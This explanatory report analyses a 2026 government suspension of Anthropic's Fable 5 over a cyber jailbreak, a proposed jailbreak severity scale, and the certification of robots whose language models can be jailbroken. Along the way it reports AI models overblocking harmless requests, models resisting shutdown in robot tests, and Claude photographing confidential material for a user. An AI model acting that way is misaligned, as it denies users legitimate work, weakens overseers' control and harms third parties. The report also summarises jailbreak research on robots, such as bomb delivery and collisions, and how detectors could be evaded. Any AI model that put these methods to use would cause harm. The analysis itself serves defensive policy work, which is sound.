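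Anthropic and the government were already in a bitter dispute. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, and the government had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, denied that the dispute influenced the June order. Outsiders can't check his denial, because the government published neither its evidence nor the standard it applied.

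### What the jailbreak gave an attacker

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the shutdown, said that the demonstration Anthropic had reviewed found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak.

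Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested this more carefully and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. The more alarming result was the code that demonstrated how to exploit one of them, and all eight models that Anthropic tried could produce it, including Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models. Taking Fable 5 offline therefore denied attackers very little, particularly because Kimi K2.7 is an open-weight model and cannot be recalled by an American order.

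Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but Katie Moussouris, who had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. The government has not published any test that contradicts Anthropic's.

The comparison covers only the flaws that Amazon's researchers found, whereas officials worried about what a better attacker might do with the same technique. Fable 5's underlying model can find flaws that weaker models miss, and a jailbreak that works on easy code might also work on hard code. Testers could have checked this by trying the technique on programs with flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. If the technique had exposed those flaws, officials would have had a strong case. Anthropic says the technique revealed no such ability, but the comparisons it describes all concern the flaws in Amazon's report.

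Other people also claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Schneier on Security wrote that the restriction on cyberattacks had been "bypassed within days," and Resilient Cyber mentions a claim by Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker. Such claims are very weak evidence of danger until someone checks what the model produced and whether other tools could have produced it.

The government's treatment of GPT-5.6 Sol makes the June decision look inconsistent as well as poorly supported. AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks of Sol before its July launch, yet the government did not withdraw it. The reported jailbreak of Fable 5 was far narrower. Sol may have been less capable than Mythos 5, which would justify some difference in treatment, but hardly a worldwide shutdown over only the narrower jailbreak.

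### The fix and its cost to honest users

Anthropic says its new classifier fails to block the reported technique in under 1% of cases, and that even then the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic also says that CAISI had considered even the old safeguards extremely strong. The government thus accepted a fix for one technique after reportedly demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass.

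The fix probably did little for public safety. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 and other models could find the same vulnerabilities. An attacker who wanted only what Amazon's researchers got could therefore probably still get it from Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

The classifier flags more of honest users' harmless requests during routine programming. To decide what to block, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. It prohibits work that mainly helps criminals, such as writing ransomware. It also blocks high-risk work that honest professionals do every day, such as authorised attempts to break into a client's network, until it can better verify who is asking. It allows some low-risk work but blocks much of it as a safety margin. It intends to allow benign work, such as debugging, but the safety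 margin blocks some of that too.

Finding a flaw counts as low-risk if other models can find it too, and high-risk if they can't. A classifier can't determine from a request to check a program which kind of flaw the search will find, so it must either allow some dangerous searches or block a lot of ordinary maintenance. Anthropic mostly chose to block.

Fable 5 was already unusually restrictive before the June order. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged its filters almost certainly stricter than any other frontier model's, citing the question "What is protein?" as an example. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that the company knowingly accepted many false alarms in biology so that it could release the model for other uses. Anthropic later refined the biology classifier.

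*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming test, the rate of fallback to Opus 4.8 reached 100%. A customer who didn't know about the fallback would have mistaken Opus 4.8's score for Fable 5's. Anthropic had also at first degraded some answers about training AI models without telling users. After complaints, it stopped doing this and began telling users when it switched models.

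A rule that lets any successful bypass justify withdrawing a model would penalize cautious developers. Opus 4.8 could find the flaws in Amazon's report without a bypass, so there was no jailbreak to report. Fable 5 blocked the same harmless work, so getting it to do that work counted as a jailbreak. A developer could protect itself under this rule by blocking less. A sensible rule would ignore bypasses that only get a model to do harmless work it blocks as a precaution.

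### A scale for cyber jailbreaks

During the June talks, Anthropic and the government reportedly discussed a joint way of judging later jailbreaks. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (no real severity) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

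An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the points.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools can do the same | Experts get much faster, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many different tasks |
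| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret held by a trusted researcher | Already public |

If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. An assessor may raise that level, for example because the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or because nobody can fix it soon, but may not lower it.

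The zero rule would probably have decided the June case. If Anthropic's comparisons were right, Amazon's jailbreak provided no capability gain and belonged in CJS-0. If a test on harder code had shown that it unlocked Mythos-level abilities, the other three axes would have counted and the rating could have been much higher. With the scale, the two sides would at least have had a reason to run that test instead of arguing about who was being reckless.

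### One jailbreak at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the zero rule with Log4Shell, a real flaw in a very widely used logging tool. In this hypothetical, someone jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and gets it to discover the flaw, which no other tool or model can find at that point. The jailbreak gets a level above zero because it gives an attacker something new and dangerous.

Breadth would add nothing to the rating if the jailbreak worked only on Log4Shell. But an assessor could raise the level because Log4Shell affected so many systems. Without that power, which exists for cases like this, the scale could badly underrate a narrow jailbreak that revealed one catastrophic flaw.

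Now suppose someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds Log4Shell in the same way. Every security scanner already detects the flaw, so the jailbreak adds no capability and its rating falls to CJS-0, even though the model did the same thing in both cases.

For decisions about withdrawal, a jailbreak's score should fall once attackers can get the same help from other tools, because removing the model would no longer deprive them of anything. Each score therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones on cyber tasks by roughly four to seven months, so a jailbreak that deserved CJS-3 in January might deserve CJS-0 by the autumn, even if the developer had done nothing about it.

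### Where the scale falls short

The moving baseline could excuse weak safeguards. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each have a chatbot that, when jailbroken, reveals how to break into the same payment system. Each company could count the other's chatbot as an existing tool and score its own jailbreak at zero. The scale should therefore compare a jailbroken model with other models whose safeguards are working, and with open-weight models that people can download. Even then, it would measure only what one jailbreak adds, so a government could see only scores of zero for a year while attackers' tools steadily improved.

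Developers would also be grading themselves. The draft lets an assessor raise a level but appoints nobody to overrule a developer that set it too low. The rule against lowering a score offers little protection if a developer can choose zero at the start. Most of the disagreement will be about capability gain, and the developer will usually have the best data on it. CAISI or another independent tester should repeat the comparison whenever a developer's score would decide whether a model stays available.

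Resilient Cyber compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. Research found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS score alone was equivalent to choosing at random, partly because the score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. The US cybersecurity agency has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a method that includes more context. The CJS scale has a similar weakness. The same jailbreak technique could get the same score whether it is used on a customer-service chatbot or on an agent that controls a company's servers, although the second case is far more dangerous.

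The scale also covers only cyberattacks. A biological version would need a different baseline, because no patch can remove the danger of instructions for making a pathogen. It should probably give less weight to breadth, since detailed help with one pathogen could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

No government or rival developer appears to have formally adopted the CJS scale by early December 2026, and Anthropic does not appear to have published a revision. The scale's main rival is the AI Vulnerability Scoring System from OWASP, a software security nonprofit. That system, which had reached version 0.8 by the summer, covers more kinds of flaw, including tampering with training data, and focuses first on agents. Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of the OWASP project, favors merging the two efforts under a body that AI companies don't control. Representatives of Anthropic,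 Google and Microsoft are also founding members, so a merger seems feasible. OWASP's wider scope is useful for companies that run agents, but the CJS scale's emphasis on capability gain is better suited to deciding whether to withdraw a model.

### What a fair withdrawal procedure would need

Whether a government should withdraw a model depends on how much extra harm a shutdown would prevent and how much it would cost. Suppose that taking a model offline costs its users $20 million a day, and that criminals with a working jailbreak would do $400 million of damage a day that they couldn't do otherwise. A shutdown is then worthwhile if officials think there is more than a 5% chance that the jailbreak works this well. If instead the criminals could do 95% of that damage with other tools, the jailbreak would add only $20 million a day, and a shutdown would barely break even if officials were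 certain that it worked.

These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate precisely at short notice. But they show why a government can reasonably act on a small probability when the capability gain is large, and why proof that a jailbreak exists is not enough when the gain is small. The law should therefore set a threshold based on capability gain and breadth, with a separate ground for withdrawal when criminals are already using a jailbreak to cause serious harm. It should apply the threshold to every developer with a model of similar ability.

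Before acting, officials should give the developer their evidence in writing, and CAISI should try to reproduce the jailbreak and compare the results with other models. In June, Anthropic got verbal evidence and a letter that didn't explain the threat. Some evidence may come from spies, but the government could still show it to a few company employees and an independent expert who have security clearances. Just Security recommends that the Commerce Department also publish guidance on the threat, what would remove it and whether other models might have the same weakness.

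A shutdown should also be the last of several steps. Fable 5 could already pass blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic could have sent every request to analyse code to Opus 4.8 for a few days while testers examined the jailbreak, and people who used Fable 5 for other work would not have noticed. This would have inconvenienced programmers, and a determined attacker might have disguised a request to get around it, but it would have addressed most of the danger with far less disruption than a shutdown.

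An emergency, such as a hostile group using a jailbreak to attack power stations, won't leave time for all this. Officials should be able to suspend the model immediately, but the order should lapse after perhaps 72 hours unless they show an independent reviewer enough evidence to renew it. The developer should also be able to appeal quickly. Legislators could add these limits to the emergency powers in the SAFE AI Act.

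The order should also set an achievable condition that the developer has to meet to get the model back. No developer can ensure that nobody bypasses the safeguards, so a better condition would be that independent testers can no longer use the reported technique, or close variations on it, to get help beyond what other available tools provide. If Anthropic's comparisons were right, Fable 5 already met that condition on the day it went offline.

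## Can a robot be certified if its language model can be jailbroken?

Certification before sale is especially important for robots and other embodied systems because they can injure people, and blocking a jailbreak or withdrawing the product afterwards cannot undo an injury. Assessors can already certify that many robots will stop before they hit someone, even if their language model is easy to jailbreak, but they cannot yet certify that a robot will refuse a harmful task that it can carry out slowly and gently, such as filming a patient or delivering a bomb.

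### From a sentence to a movement

Suppose a nurse tells a hospital robot to take a blood sample to the laboratory. The robot has to recognise its surroundings, plan a route and drive its motors. Engineers used to write separate software for each of these jobs, but an AI model can now do any or all of them.

In the simpler design, a language model plans the robot's actions. It receives the nurse's words and some sensor data, then chooses from the commands the robot accepts, such as going to a room or picking up a tube. Ordinary control software turns each command into movements of the wheels and arm.

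A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and an instruction as input and produces the motor commands itself. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* describes one popular way to build such a model. Developers start with a model trained on text and images and reassign the least-used items in its vocabulary to represent movements. They then train it on recordings of people operating a robot by remote control, until it can produce similar movements in response to an instruction.

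A jailbreak can enter through any input where the model accepts words. To affect a planner, it has to produce commands that the robot can carry out, so a bomb recipe, which would count as a successful jailbreak of a chatbot, wouldn't be enough. With a vision-language-action (VLA) model, the harmful output is the robot's movement, and there may be no written plan for a filter to check beforehand. The attacker's words don't have to describe harm either, since an instruction to swing an arm to the left is dangerous only if someone is standing there.

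Robot makers also have good reason to run the model on the robot, because delays or a lost connection could interrupt a task. The Physical AI Safety Institute points out that this makes misuse harder to prevent. The developer loses the safeguards that run on its servers, as it does with an open-weight model.

### What jailbroken robots have done

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, reported the first successful jailbreak of a commercial robot already in use, the Go2 robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree. The Go2 ran on GPT-3.5, and the researchers could reach its model only by speaking to it. They also attacked a wheeled robot that used GPT-4o as its planner, and Dolphins, a self-driving model from Nvidia. The systems refused direct requests for harmful actions, but the jailbreak often succeeded on every task. The tasks included delivering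 a bomb, covert surveillance, identifying weapons and colliding with people.

In the self-driving test, the researchers showed Dolphins seven short video clips and asked it for dangerous driving plans, so the test involved no moving car. The two physical robots ran on models that are now very old. The results show that a jailbreak can make a robot physically move, but they are poor evidence of how often current robots would fail.

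The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes similar results from the BadRobot study, which tested 230 malicious requests on three research systems that use language models to control robots. All three were vulnerable, and the harmful actions included blocking emergency exits.

The survey also covers a 2025 study in which Jones and colleagues applied jailbreaks designed for language models to VLA models in simulation. The jailbreaks could make the models produce any movement in their range, and the effect often lasted well into the task. Failure First cites research in which the effect lasted for up to 80 movement steps, so a single sentence at the start could control much of what the robot did afterwards.

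Newer safety tests for embodied systems also run almost entirely in simulation, according to *Open questions in physical AI safety*, an overview of research from 2025 and 2026. A simulated test can show that a model directed a simulated robot to pour boiling water over someone's hand, but not whether a real robot, with imperfect sensors and a slipping grip, could do it. The VLA tests therefore show that these models are easy to misdirect, but they don't measure how often a jailbroken robot would hurt someone.

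For now, robots' unreliability provides some protection against harm from jailbreaks. The Physical AI Safety Institute puts the success rate of current robot models at around 80% to 90% on tasks in controlled tests. A robot that completes each task 85% of the time would complete a harmful errand of five tasks about 44% of the time. Manufacturers have to make robots more reliable before people will buy them for their homes, but this will also make a jailbroken robot more dangerous.

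### How engineers certify a machine

Certification starts with a hazard analysis. The manufacturer lists the ways the machine could injure people during normal use and foreseeable misuse, and estimates how likely and how severe each injury would be. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), then requires the manufacturer to design hazards out where it can, add protective measures for those that remain, and warn users of any risk that is left.

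A safety function is a protective measure that the machine itself performs, such as stopping when someone comes too close. In industrial robots, these functions commonly have to meet "performance level d" of the standard ISO 13849, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. Because a million hours is about 114 years, engineers calculate the failure rate from those of simple parts instead of measuring it by running the robot. They also duplicate the important parts and check what happens when each one breaks.

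These calculations don't work for a language model, which can do something dangerous even when none of its parts has broken. *Open questions in physical AI safety* reports that engineers have no accepted way to certify a learned controller to these levels. The usual solution is to keep the model out of the safety functions. A separate safety controller runs simple, fixed software, has its own sensors and can always stop the motors directly, whatever movement the model requests.

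The controller has to know how close a person may come before it must stop the robot. The standards ISO 13855 and ISO 10218 explain how to calculate this protective distance. A simplified and slightly cautious version for a moving robot is:

*S* = (*v*ₚ + *v*ᵣ) × *T* + *C*

Here *v*ₚ is the person's speed, *v*ᵣ is the robot's speed, *T* is the time needed to detect the person and stop, and *C* is a margin for measurement errors and outstretched arms. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the robot approaches at 1 metre per second, and detecting and stopping take 0.4 seconds. In that time the person covers 0.64 metres and the robot covers at most 0.40 metres. Adding a margin of 0.2 metres gives 1.24 metres, so the controller must begin to stop the robot whenever anyone comes within that distance. The full formula gives a slightly shorter distance because it accounts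 for the robot slowing down as it brakes.

The calculation doesn't depend on the language model. Even if a jailbreak made the model order the hospital robot to drive into a nurse, the robot would still stop in time. An assessor can check the scanner, brakes and controller without prompting the model.

The safety controller must also enforce the robot's top speed. If a jailbroken model could order the robot to travel at 3 metres per second, the protective distance would rise to 2.04 metres, even if braking took no longer, and a controller set to 1.24 metres would react too late. The controller must also allow for whatever the robot is carrying, because a robot holding a two-metre pole can hit someone from well outside a distance calculated for its bare arm.

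It is harder to protect people from humanoid robots because these robots need power to stay upright. If a controller cuts the power to a humanoid 1.7 metres tall, its head could land about 1.7 metres away. Adding this to the earlier figure gives a protective distance of nearly 3 metres, more than the width of many hospital corridors. A humanoid therefore needs a way to crouch or sit down safely, which depends on its balancing software continuing to work. *Open questions in physical AI safety* gives other examples where stopping is dangerous, such as a drone in flight or a robot holding something hot.

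### Harm at a safe speed

*Open questions in physical AI safety* separates action safety (avoiding collisions and excessive force) from decision safety (doing the right thing in the circumstances). It describes action safety as largely solved and decision safety as almost unguarded. This overstates the progress on action safety for humanoids, but the distinction is useful.

A jailbroken hospital robot could take the wrong medicine to a child, bring a knife to a confused patient, film people undressing or park in front of a fire exit, all at walking pace and without touching anyone. In 2024, Robey and colleagues reported jailbreaking robots into performing four kinds of task. A perfect safety controller would have prevented only one of them, the collisions.

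The same movement can be harmless or cause serious harm. The Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* gives the example of pouring boiling water from a kettle, which involves the same tilt and flow whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Better sensors would help in that case, but they would help less when the difference lies in someone's intentions. *Open questions in physical AI safety* points out that pressing hard enough to break a person's ribs can be right during resuscitation and is otherwise an assault.

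Refusal training for chatbots doesn't reliably carry over to robots. The Physical AI Safety Institute describes an experiment by Sharrock and colleagues in which Claude steered a robot, photographed confidential material and gave the picture to a user who had asked for it. The institute adds that the same model refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text. Claude did this without being jailbroken, so even a model that resisted every known jailbreak could fail this test.

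The risk from jailbreaking a robot also depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do. Someone who wants to move a bomb across a car park can already use a remote-controlled car, so jailbreaking their own delivery robot may add very little. The gain is larger when a stranger can take over someone else's robot. For example, a hospital visitor could use the hospital's robot to get into a medicine store they can't normally enter. For many robots, limiting who may give instructions could prevent more harm than teaching the model to recognise harmful instructions.

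### What European law will require

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, but robots already on the market under the older rules can stay there. It requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation", where appropriate to the risks. Given the demonstrations since 2024, a manufacturer could hardly argue that a jailbreak was unforeseeable. Machines with some autonomy and "self-evolving" behaviour must also stay within their "defined task and movement space", so such a robot would break the rule if it left its route because a stranger told it to.

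However, the requirements for control systems don't specify any test with adversarial prompts. The regulation also defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, which excludes most covert filming. It is unclear whether an owner who jailbreaks their own robot counts as a "third party". A general-purpose home robot might not be covered at all if it counts as a household appliance, because the regulation excludes appliances that fall under certain EU laws on electrical and radio equipment.

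Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, six categories must have an outside assessment. Two of these cover systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions. An outside assessor would have to examine the system a hospital robot uses to detect people and stop, if that system relies on machine learning. But if the robot has a simple safety controller and a separate language model that plans its errands, neither category requires an outside assessment of the language model.

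Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* interprets "self-evolving behaviour" broadly enough that it may include models that finished learning before they went on sale. Intertek, a certification company, would gain business from this interpretation, but the interpretation is plausible because the rule would otherwise miss most AI systems, whose parameters stay fixed once they are in use. Even so, it covers only models that perform safety functions, which a well-designed robot's planner does not.

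CENELEC's draft European standard *Safety of machinery* (2026) would address malicious tampering by requiring manufacturers to assess threats, protect the machine's connections and log changes to its software. But the draft defines corruption as an accidental or illegitimate modification of the machine's data. A jailbreak may modify no data, because the robot can receive it as speech through a microphone installed for spoken commands. The draft also excludes external services, which would include a language model in the cloud, though it covers the robot's connection to that service.

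The draft assumes that a vulnerability can't create a new hazard. This is reasonable for a factory press, which has only one function, but a general-purpose robot could pick up a knife that its manufacturer never considered in the hazard analysis.

The AI Act would have filled some of these gaps, but the Digital Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) took machinery out of the Act's main rules for high-risk systems in July 2026. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's rules for machinery would have started on the same day, so the move doesn't lengthen the wait. Manufacturers will still be able to sell robots under the new Machinery Regulation for about 18 months before any of these AI requirements apply.

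Industry and labour disagree about the change. *AI omnibus* (2026), from the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, welcomes the end of double assessments and estimates that a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer would save up to €600,000 in the first year. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that AI increasingly does the job of mechanical safeguards, so its failure could kill someone. A single assessment is a sensible way to save money, provided the Commission carries over the AI Act's requirements in full. Because these requirements cover attacks by third parties, they will probably lead to some adversarial testing.

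It is harder to determine which robots they will cover. Under the amended AI Act, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, or if its failure endangers people or property. A language model that plans errands doesn't meet the first condition, because the amendment excludes automation and convenience from safety functions. It could meet the second if a jailbreak could lead to an injury, but a manufacturer could argue that the robot's safety controller would prevent the injury. A better safety controller therefore weakens the legal case for examining the language model, even though the controller doesn't prevent harm that the robot causes while moving at a safe speed.

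Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a large general-purpose model to carry out adversarial testing, even if a robot maker later uses the model. Those tests could miss the failure that Sharrock and colleagues found unless the developer also tests the model in a robot.

### Standards elsewhere

International standards take the same approach as European law. *Embodied AI* (2025), a review of risks and policy, explains that ISO 10218:2025 covers risk assessment, safe design and stopping functions for industrial robots. ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, emphasises reliable sensors and checks that combine several kinds of sensor. These checks are useful against accidents, but they may not detect a jailbreak, because a jailbroken robot may still perceive its surroundings correctly.

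ISO 10218 and ISO 13482 were little help to makers of humanoids for factories. BSI explains that ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around, ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial workplaces, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that have to balance. ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1 for balancing robots, and its committee was reviewing a draft by June 2026. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it wouldn't cover a humanoid in a home or shop. A second part will cover how companies install and use the robots.

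In the United States, UL 3300 covers service, education and entertainment robots, and deals mainly with fire, electric shock and mechanical injury. China is developing a set of national standards for humanoids that includes safety and ethics, but many of the detailed standards are still to come.

| Rule or standard | Status in early December 2026 | Does it require tests with adversarial prompts? |
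|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Not expressly, but manufacturers must consider malicious attempts that could cause injury |
| AI requirements for EU machinery | Due by 2 August 2028 | Probably, for the systems they cover |
| CENELEC draft on corruption | Draft | No, it concerns changes to software and data |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Published | No |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft | Its published scope doesn't mention them |
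| UL 3300 | Published | No known requirement |
| China's humanoid standards | In development | No known requirement |

A manufacturer could therefore meet every robot standard in the table without trying a single jailbreak. *Embodied AI* suggests that future robot evaluations include resistance to jailbreaks, but calls it unrealistic to expect today's consumer-safety laboratories, which test things like materials and locks, to evaluate these systems. Few organisations are good at testing both brakes and language models. Having machinery assessors work with jailbreak specialists would be more practical than having either learn the other's job.

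### Interlocks, detectors, whitelists and recertification

Failure First proposes hardware interlocks, which would keep brakes, power and other critical systems beyond the model's control. This is the strongest of the proposals, and makers of industrial robots already know how to build them. Another reason to use interlocks is that, according to *Open questions in physical AI safety*, AI models in some tests on physical robots resisted being shut down even when their instructions told them to allow it. An emergency stop should therefore never depend on the model's cooperation.

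Interlocks can also prevent some of the harm a robot could do while moving at a safe speed. A medicine drawer that opens only with a nurse's badge protects patients even if someone has fully jailbroken the robot. Cameras are harder to restrict because the robot needs them to navigate. The maker could still limit the robot to using images for navigation and prevent the model from saving or sending them.

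Independent failure detectors would monitor the robot and override the model if something seemed wrong. Failure First recommends one called SAFE, which examines a model's internal activity for signs that a task is about to fail. SAFE could be useful against accidents, but a jailbroken robot that successfully delivers a bomb isn't failing at its task. SAFE also relies on the internal activity of the model it is supposed to check, so the same jailbreak might compromise both.

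False alarms would be a problem too. Suppose a detector checks the robot once a second and raises a false alarm in one check out of 10,000. It would stop the robot about three times in an eight-hour shift. The stops would be a nuisance in a warehouse and could be dangerous if the robot was helping a patient to stand.

A command whitelist restricts the model to a fixed list of messages, and the robot's control software ignores everything else. Failure First proposes a strict format of this kind between the model and the lower-level controllers. Listing the permitted movements isn't enough, though. The wheeled robot in the 2024 tests accepted only high-level commands from its language model, and the jailbreak still worked because driving somewhere and taking a picture are both ordinary actions.

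The whitelist should therefore specify whole tasks, including which objects the robot may carry, where it may take them and who may ask. A hospital robot that can only take sealed boxes from the pharmacy to five wards would be of little use to an attacker, but it also couldn't help a nurse with anything else. Whitelists suit robots with narrow jobs but conflict with the main selling point of a general-purpose robot. They are also harder to apply to a VLA model, which produces a stream of motor commands instead of named tasks.

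*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) argues for several layers of protection that take context into account. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) summarises the recommendations: explicit rules in the model's instructions, safety checks at several stages, and training data that includes safety information. The rules are probably the weakest layer, since a jailbreak can get past them. Checks at several stages are more promising, especially if they don't all rely on the same model.

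Recertification after updates would address a gap in European law. The Machinery Regulation requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but a change counts as one only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it. The change must also create or increase a risk, and require altered safety controls or extra measures for stability or strength. A robot maker that plans to replace its language model every three months would therefore probably not need a new assessment, even if the new model were much easier to jailbreak.

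As with chatbots, the amount of retesting could depend on the size of the change. If the safety controller is separate, the assessor needs to re-examine it only when it changes or when an update gives the robot new abilities that undermine the original calculations. For other updates, testers could rerun known jailbreaks before the new model reaches customers, because a jailbreak that works on one hospital's robot would probably work on every robot that runs the same model.

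### A trial that could settle it

A good trial would assume that the jailbreak has already succeeded. Testers would disconnect the language model from a real robot and send the commands themselves, using any command the model could have sent. They would try to make the robot hit crash-test dummies that moved around the room like staff and patients. This would be a harsher test than any jailbreak, because the testers would have complete control over the commands.

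If 3,000 varied and reasonably independent attempts produced no dangerous impact, the rate of such impacts would be below about 0.1% under those conditions, with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as for failed jailbreaks. At five minutes each, they would take 250 hours, or about a week for five robots working ten hours a day. A robot that passed could be certified against collisions whatever language model it used. A robot that failed would need a better safety controller rather than better refusal training.

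The testers would then reconnect the model and try to jailbreak it by speaking or typing, as a real attacker would. They might use 200 harmful tasks that involve no excessive speed or force, with blunt knives, dummy medicines and fake confidential papers as props. Each task would have a harmless counterpart, such as taking the knife to a cook instead of a child-sized dummy. The testers would repeat the tasks with each proposed defence switched on and off.

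They should also run the same tasks in simulation. If the simulated results closely matched those from the real robot, assessors could do most retesting after updates on a computer overnight. *Open questions in physical AI safety* lists a close match among the findings that would change its conclusions, because testing robots would then become an ordinary benchmarking problem. If the results differed widely, simulated safety scores would be a poor basis for a certificate.

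The trial could have different results for different robots. Suppose task whitelists reduced the share of harmful tasks completed from 60% to 2%, while the robot still did 95% of the harmless ones. Regulators could then reasonably certify robots with whitelists for a stated list of jobs. If no defence worked nearly as well for robots that accept any instruction, regulators could still certify those robots for collision safety. The certificate should state that it doesn't cover misuse of the language model, and hospitals should keep such robots away from medicine stores and children's wards.
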